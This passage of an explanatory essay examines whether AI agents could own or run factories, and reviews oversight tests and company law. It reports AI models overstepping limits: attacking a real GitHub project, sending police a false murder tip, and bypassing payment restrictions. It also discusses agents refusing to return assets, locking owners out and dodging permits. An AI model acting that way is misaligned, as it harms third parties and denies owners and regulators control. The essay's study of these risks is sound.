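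In October, AISI and Anthropic published further analysis. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI found that the model kept going even after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Because models differ this much, an insurer or licensing body would have to approve a particular model and check again after each replacement.

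The second set of incidents involved ordinary websites, including some that US government agencies run. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports Anthropic's 9 October disclosure that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated exercise in July. The website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic said that in most of its cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

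In two cases involving payment restrictions, models obtained public data without paying the usual fee, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The model that sent the fake murder tip to police had instructions not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but no explicit instruction against filling in forms. Geo News also points out that Pennsylvania's law against knowingly giving police false information applies to "a person", so it would not cover the model itself.

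Anthropic described the real-world impact of these incidents as minimal, and none of the agents had been put in charge of anyone's property. But an owner controls an agent largely through restrictions, such as a spending limit, a locked control panel or a condition in a permit. If Ana's agent had a $10,000 limit and needed a $12,000 spindle, it might split the purchase into two payments. A production target that the mills could not safely meet would resemble the impossible task in AISI's test. An owner could reduce that risk by setting realistic targets and giving the agent an easy way to report that it could not meet one.

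AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised action, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company has since turned off internet access in all its internal tests until it is confident of catching such behaviour. Ana would find it harder to cut off her agent's internet access, because the agent needs to reach suppliers and customers to run her shop.

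### What a test for factories would need to measure

None of these trials comes close to factory ownership. The largest budget, $100,000, would not equip much of a production line, and no agent controlled machinery that could easily kill someone. A company could also intervene at any time, as the people running the office shop did after the false election, so the results cannot show how an agent would behave in an ownerless company or with its own property.

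Many of the failures also involved older models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the first shop, is several generations old, and a current model might never sell a cube below cost. But more capable models have not always behaved better, as Andon Labs found with Fable 5.

The most useful test would check whether an agent gives the assets back when told to. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the office shop, told CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that an owner would not want to wake up to find the AI had "locked you out of the company". Testers could let an agent build up a profitable workshop, then order it to hand the workshop over without warning and at a bad moment for the business. They would record whether it gave up every password and whether the machines still ran under different software.

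A second test would set an ambitious production target and then block it with a safety guard or an exhausted budget. Testers would count how often the agent stopped to ask and how often it got around the obstacle. They could also give the agent standing permission to reinvest and see what it bought. Buying a second mill to meet existing orders would be ordinary business, but buying up the local supply of cutting tools would look more like what Opus 5 did in the simulation.

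The agent's own records would not be enough to judge any of this, so testers could compare them with electricity meter readings, stock counts and bank statements that the agent could not alter. They should also run several copies of the same model in supposedly separate companies, because AISI's agents used each other's accounts though nobody had planned it.

The number of runs also matters. If a failure has the same chance p in each run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after n runs without a failure.

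| Runs without a failure | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3, as in Project Fetch | 63% |
| 5, as in Vending-Bench 2 | 45% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An owner who wanted to be confident that an agent would refuse to hand over a plant less than once in a thousand years would need about 3,000 year-long runs without a refusal. That is possible in a simulation, but a model might behave differently once it recognised one, and AISI could not establish when its agents believed they were in a test. Delaware's sandbox could supply evidence from real companies, but too few to reveal rare failures. People testing physical machines could learn more from each run by counting near misses, such as a robot entering an empty restricted area, because these should happen far more often than injuries. Human managers should run the same workshop for comparison, since they also cut corners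 when a target is hard to meet.

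## Could a ban or a condition on ownership be enforced?

A government could require an AI agent to pass such tests before running a factory, or forbid AI ownership altogether. Either rule would work only if officials could tell which companies it covered. Forming an American company is quick and cheap, most states do not ask who really owns it, and a founder who dislikes one state's rules can register in another. Some legal scholars conclude that nobody could enforce a ban on AI-controlled companies. Their case is strong for companies, but a factory is much harder to hide or move than the company that owns it.

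### An ownerless company without a new law

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed the best-known way to create an ownerless company. Bayern (2014) suggested that an LLC with no members would suit software that already ran by itself. The method has four steps, according to Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* Ana could follow them with her machine shop:

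1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, under which the company does whatever the AI agent decides.
3. She transfers the mills, the agent's computers and any rights in its software to the LLC.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

The LLC would still own the mills and be bound by the agreement to follow the agent's decisions, but nobody inside the company could overrule the agent. The agent would need to know how to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but it would not have to be very intelligent.

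Bayern uses LLCs because the law on corporations is stricter. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* notes that a corporation's managers must be human, while a legal person may manage other kinds of firm. It recommends keeping AI managers out of corporations, which it considers more consequential than other firms. That distinction is an odd one for factories, since an LLC can own an oil refinery.

The fourth step is the controversial one. Under a model statute that several states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can change this period, because the 90-day rule is not on the statute's list of rules that an agreement cannot override. Virginia lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default time limit.

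### Would a court accept it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks a company controlled only by software would be an absurd result, and that courts would find a way to prevent it. Scherer's argument in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), as Bayern quotes it, relies partly on New York's definition of an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Under that definition, Scherer argues, an LLC without members would no longer be an LLC. Scherer also points out that the statute calls a manager "him or her", which suggests that legislators expected humans to be in charge.

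Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute allows an LLC to have no members temporarily. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, despite the statute's pronouns. Even a dissolved LLC can take years to wind up its business, and its agreement might leave the agent in charge of the process.

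In discussing whether robot ownership is absurd, Bayern describes a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. If they sued, they would struggle to show that anyone had wronged them, and a court that dissolved the LLC would have to decide who got the house. Judges would therefore have little reason to undo a sale that had harmed nobody.

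The example is less reassuring for a factory. An injured worker or an unpaid supplier would have an obvious claim, and a state attorney general might ask a court to close the company. Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. But the drafters who allowed LLCs without members were mainly thinking of companies formed in advance that did not yet have an owner. A judge could accept those while doubting that anyone meant an LLC to run a foundry without members indefinitely. No court appears to have decided the question.

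Bayern also describes two ways around an unfavourable ruling. In the first, Ana forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, but no human owns either one. Britain and Switzerland prohibit this kind of circular ownership.

The second keeps human members but makes them powerless. An organiser pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join an LLC whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty of them also promise to vote against everything, so even if all the others agreed, they would have only 980 votes. A law requiring every company to have a human member would not stop this arrangement, because the law would have to require a human with the practical power to overrule the agent.

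### Companies that run on code

Some US states allow software to help manage companies. Vermont passed a law in 2018 that lets an LLC use blockchain technology for all or part of its governance. Wyoming went further in 2021 and let DAOs, the token-based organisations that also appear in Argentina's bill, register as LLCs. As first passed, Wyoming's law let either the members or an algorithm manage a DAO. The public filing had to identify the programs that ran the organisation, and an algorithm could manage a DAO only if somebody could update those programs. A DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year would dissolve.

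The Wyoming law therefore recognises an algorithm as a manager, but not as an owner. This distinction could mean little if AI systems held the tokens, and a token shows how many votes its holder has without showing whether the holder is human. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, a forum post about such laws, raises the question of what would happen if most of the voters behind one of these companies were "digital minds", and whether they could elect another as an administrator.

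CityDAO, a Wyoming DAO, bought 40 acres near the town of Cody in 2021, but its human members voted on what to do with the land. Bayern's robot homeowner is hypothetical, and no ownerless company run by software is publicly known to own a house or a factory. The lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because operating agreements are private and an LLC's public record need not change when its last member leaves.

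### The owner on paper

An AI agent could avoid these legal puzzles by paying a person to be the owner. This nominee would sign the forms, appear as the LLC's only member and do whatever the agent asked. Ana would be close to a nominee if she stopped reading the agent's reports.

Finding someone to set up the company would probably not be difficult. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes experiments in which J. C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders. The corporation opened an account at one of the five largest American banks with a scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. These results are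 more than a decade old, but Sharman approached the firms by email, which an AI agent could also do.

The arrangement is risky for the agent because the nominee legally owns the company. A sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement, dismiss the agent and sell the machines. The agent could not sue, since it is not a legal person. A nominee would be more tempted to take a factory worth $5 million than a web shop worth $5,000. A ban on AI ownership could therefore make it harder for an AI system to keep a large factory, even if nobody enforced the ban directly. Using several nominees who had to act together would reduce the agent's risk, but each additional nominee might reveal the arrangement.

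### What an ownership register can catch

A register of companies' beneficial owners could link an AI system's actions to a responsible human, which *How to Count AIs* calls "thin" identity. It would not distinguish one AI agent from another, which the paper calls "thick" identity. A register might expose an ownerless company, which would have to leave the entry blank or falsify it. It might also reveal that one person was listed as the owner of 300 unrelated workshops. It would show nothing unusual about Ana, who really owns her company, or about a nominee listed as the owner of only one company.

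The United States built such a register and then abandoned most of it. In 2018, LoPucki cited an estimate that an earlier disclosure bill had a 1% chance of passing, but Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and reporting began in 2024. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* announced that the exemption was permanent.

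The rule now applies only to companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state, so Ana's LLC would not have to report. The companies that do report don't have to name their American owners. The number of companies that must report fell from about 32 million to about 20,000, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026).

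The Treasury also plans to delete the information it collected about Americans and their companies. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* puts the number of reports at about 15 million and describes a lawsuit by two county prosecutors who want to keep them, arguing that investigators cannot know in advance which companies will matter. Twenty states and the District of Columbia also sued on 27 October, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). The states say that a foreign company can escape the remaining rule by creating an American subsidiary, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026). An ownerless company formed abroad could buy an American plant through such a subsidiary.

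New York's own register depended on the federal definitions, and in December 2025 the governor vetoed a bill to end that dependence. Morgan Lewis' *Governor’s Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026) explains that the state law therefore covers only LLCs formed in other countries. Reinvent Albany, an advocacy group, puts these at 0.04% of the LLCs in the United States in *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026).

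When a company opens an account, the bank must still generally identify its main owners and at least one human who controls it. Bisanz and colleagues note that the Treasury considers this check important but has to revise the rule. For now, an American factory run by an AI agent would probably have to name a human to its bank before it had to name one to the government.

### A Delaware company with a plant in Utah

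Even a perfect register would not settle which state's rules apply. Suppose Delaware passes its bill, and an AIC formed there buys a valve factory in Utah, where the law forbids recognising an AI system as a legal person. American courts normally apply the internal affairs doctrine, under which the state where a company was formed decides how it governs itself, but Utah law would govern most of what happens at the factory.

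| Question | Whose law normally applies |
|---|---|
| May an AI agent manage the company? | Delaware's |
| Must the member pay the company's debts? | Delaware's |
| Who owns the land and the building? | Utah's |
| Which permits does the plant need? | Utah's, along with local and federal rules |
| Who is liable if a valve press injures a visitor? | Usually Utah's |
| Who can seize the machines for an unpaid judgment? | Utah's courts |
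| Who can dissolve the company? | Delaware's courts and officials |

Utah's ban would probably not affect the purchase, because the buyer is a company. If the press injured somebody, the victim could sue in Utah and collect damages from the value of the machines there. A Utah court could order the plant to close but could not dissolve its owner, which might own ten more plants elsewhere.

Ohio's bill would cause a sharper conflict, since it would void the appointment of an AI system as manager of any legal entity. A Delaware company could object that Delaware law, not Ohio law, governs who may manage it. Delaware's highest court has held that the US Constitution requires states to respect this rule, known as the internal affairs doctrine, and LoPucki thinks the US Supreme Court has come close to saying so. Ohio could instead refuse to let companies managed by AI systems do business there,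 provided this did not interfere with commerce between states.

A rule about the plant would be easier to defend. Ohio could require every foundry above a certain size to have a named person on site with the power to stop operations, whatever the owner's home state. The Delaware company could keep its AI manager but would have to hire such a person.

Europe has a similar division. In 1999 the EU's highest court ruled that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though its founders were avoiding Denmark's minimum capital rule. LoPucki thinks a treaty probably gives Delaware companies much the same right in Germany. An AIC might therefore own a German factory, but the factory's machines would still have to meet EU safety rules.

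### Competition between governments

LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, agrees with Bayern that software can control companies under existing law, and finds this alarming. An algorithm that controlled a company could hide that it was an algorithm while doing business or paying for the lobbying that Harari fears. It could also set up more companies for other algorithms. LoPucki expects such businesses to do best in crime, because nobody can arrest or imprison them. This argument is more persuasive for online fraud than for manufacturing, because the authorities can find a factory.

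LoPucki thinks the main obstacle to reform is that governments earn money by registering companies. If founders want fewer restrictions, they will register with the government that imposes the fewest, so a legislature that banned algorithmic control would mostly send them elsewhere. In an Oxford law blog post, Bayern (2019) similarly concluded that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" could prevent autonomous entities, because one permissive state is enough to allow them.

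The four state bans on AI personhood do not cover AI-run companies. The end of American ownership reporting makes a ban or condition on ownership harder to enforce. Delaware's draft rules would help only partly, because owners who disliked them could still form an ordinary LLC.

A condition attached to a factory is much harder to escape than one attached to the company's registration, because an existing factory cannot easily move. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state's new safety conditions cost a foundry $50,000 a year. If the company could avoid them by re-registering in another state for $5,000, the move would pay for itself in about five weeks. If it had to move the foundry at a cost of $2 million, that would take 40 years. But governments compete for factories as well, and a company that has not yet built its plant can still choose the most lenient state.

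Congress could stop the competition among the states by requiring every American company to have a human who could overrule its AI manager. Passing such a law would not be enough, because the officials in charge of it could exempt nearly every company, as happened with the ownership register.

An international limit would be harder still. LoPucki lists four necessary changes: direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, worldwide disclosure of beneficial owners, and automatic cooperation between countries to trace money in real time. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has long called for reliable ownership information. The United States agreed to that standard, but in 2016 the task force rated its measures inadequate. Countries that have struggled to identify the people who own their companies would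 probably find it harder to agree on which software may run those companies.

### Controlling the plant instead of the owner

These difficulties mostly concern companies, money and software. LoPucki assumes governments will fail to control the algorithms, because a program can encrypt itself and keep copies in several countries, but accepts that a government can seize any assets that remain in its territory. In practice, then, a foreign company with a local plant has to obey local rules.

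| Control | What it lets officials do | How an AI-run company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI ownership | Refuse to recognise an AI system's title | Hold title through a company |
| Ownership register | Find a human behind the company | Use a nominee or an exempt company |
| Operating permit | Set conditions before the plant starts | Stay below the size limit |
| Inspection | See what the machines are doing | Hide software settings, or move work between visits |
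| Power supply | Notice large users and cut them off | Generate electricity on site |
| Robot registration | Trace each robot and notice large fleets | Buy unregistered robots, or rent them |

The top two rows are controls on the owner, and the rest are controls on the asset. Officials who start from the assets also have a much shorter list to check. The United States had about 32 million companies that were supposed to report their owners, but it has only a few hundred thousand manufacturing sites, most of them small.

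A control on assets is easier to avoid if it applies only when they are sold. Bayern (2021) points out that LLCs offer ways around many traditional restrictions in property law. If a state required approval for every sale of a large factory, the owner could avoid the requirement by selling the LLC that held the factory, because the name on the deed would stay the same. A permit that the plant needed for every year it operated would not have this gap.

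Rules tied to assets can also fail in court. The Treasury's financial crimes office tried to make professionals involved in property sales report certain homes bought without a mortgage by companies and trusts. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside in March 2026, and *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule* (Vetri and Stapp, 2026) describes disagreement among the courts. A similar reporting rule for factories would be safer in court if Congress clearly authorised it.

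If permits were required from one megawatt of electrical demand, an AI agent that wanted 20 megawatts of machinery could try to avoid them by spreading it over 25 sites that used 0.8 megawatts each. It would need 25 leases, 25 grid connections and people to repair the machines at every site, and the electricity supplier might notice the pattern. It would be cheaper to order parts from factories that people own, where no permit would show that the customer was an AI agent.

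Asset controls also do not show who makes a plant's decisions, and an inspector who finds the plant safe may have no reason to ask. A permit could name a human with the authority to stop the plant and require an inspector to test this by arriving unannounced and telling that person to stop it. A nominee who had never seen the control room would probably fail the test, as would a competent manager whom the AI agent had locked out. The test would not work in a country whose government did not want to find out who controlled the plant.
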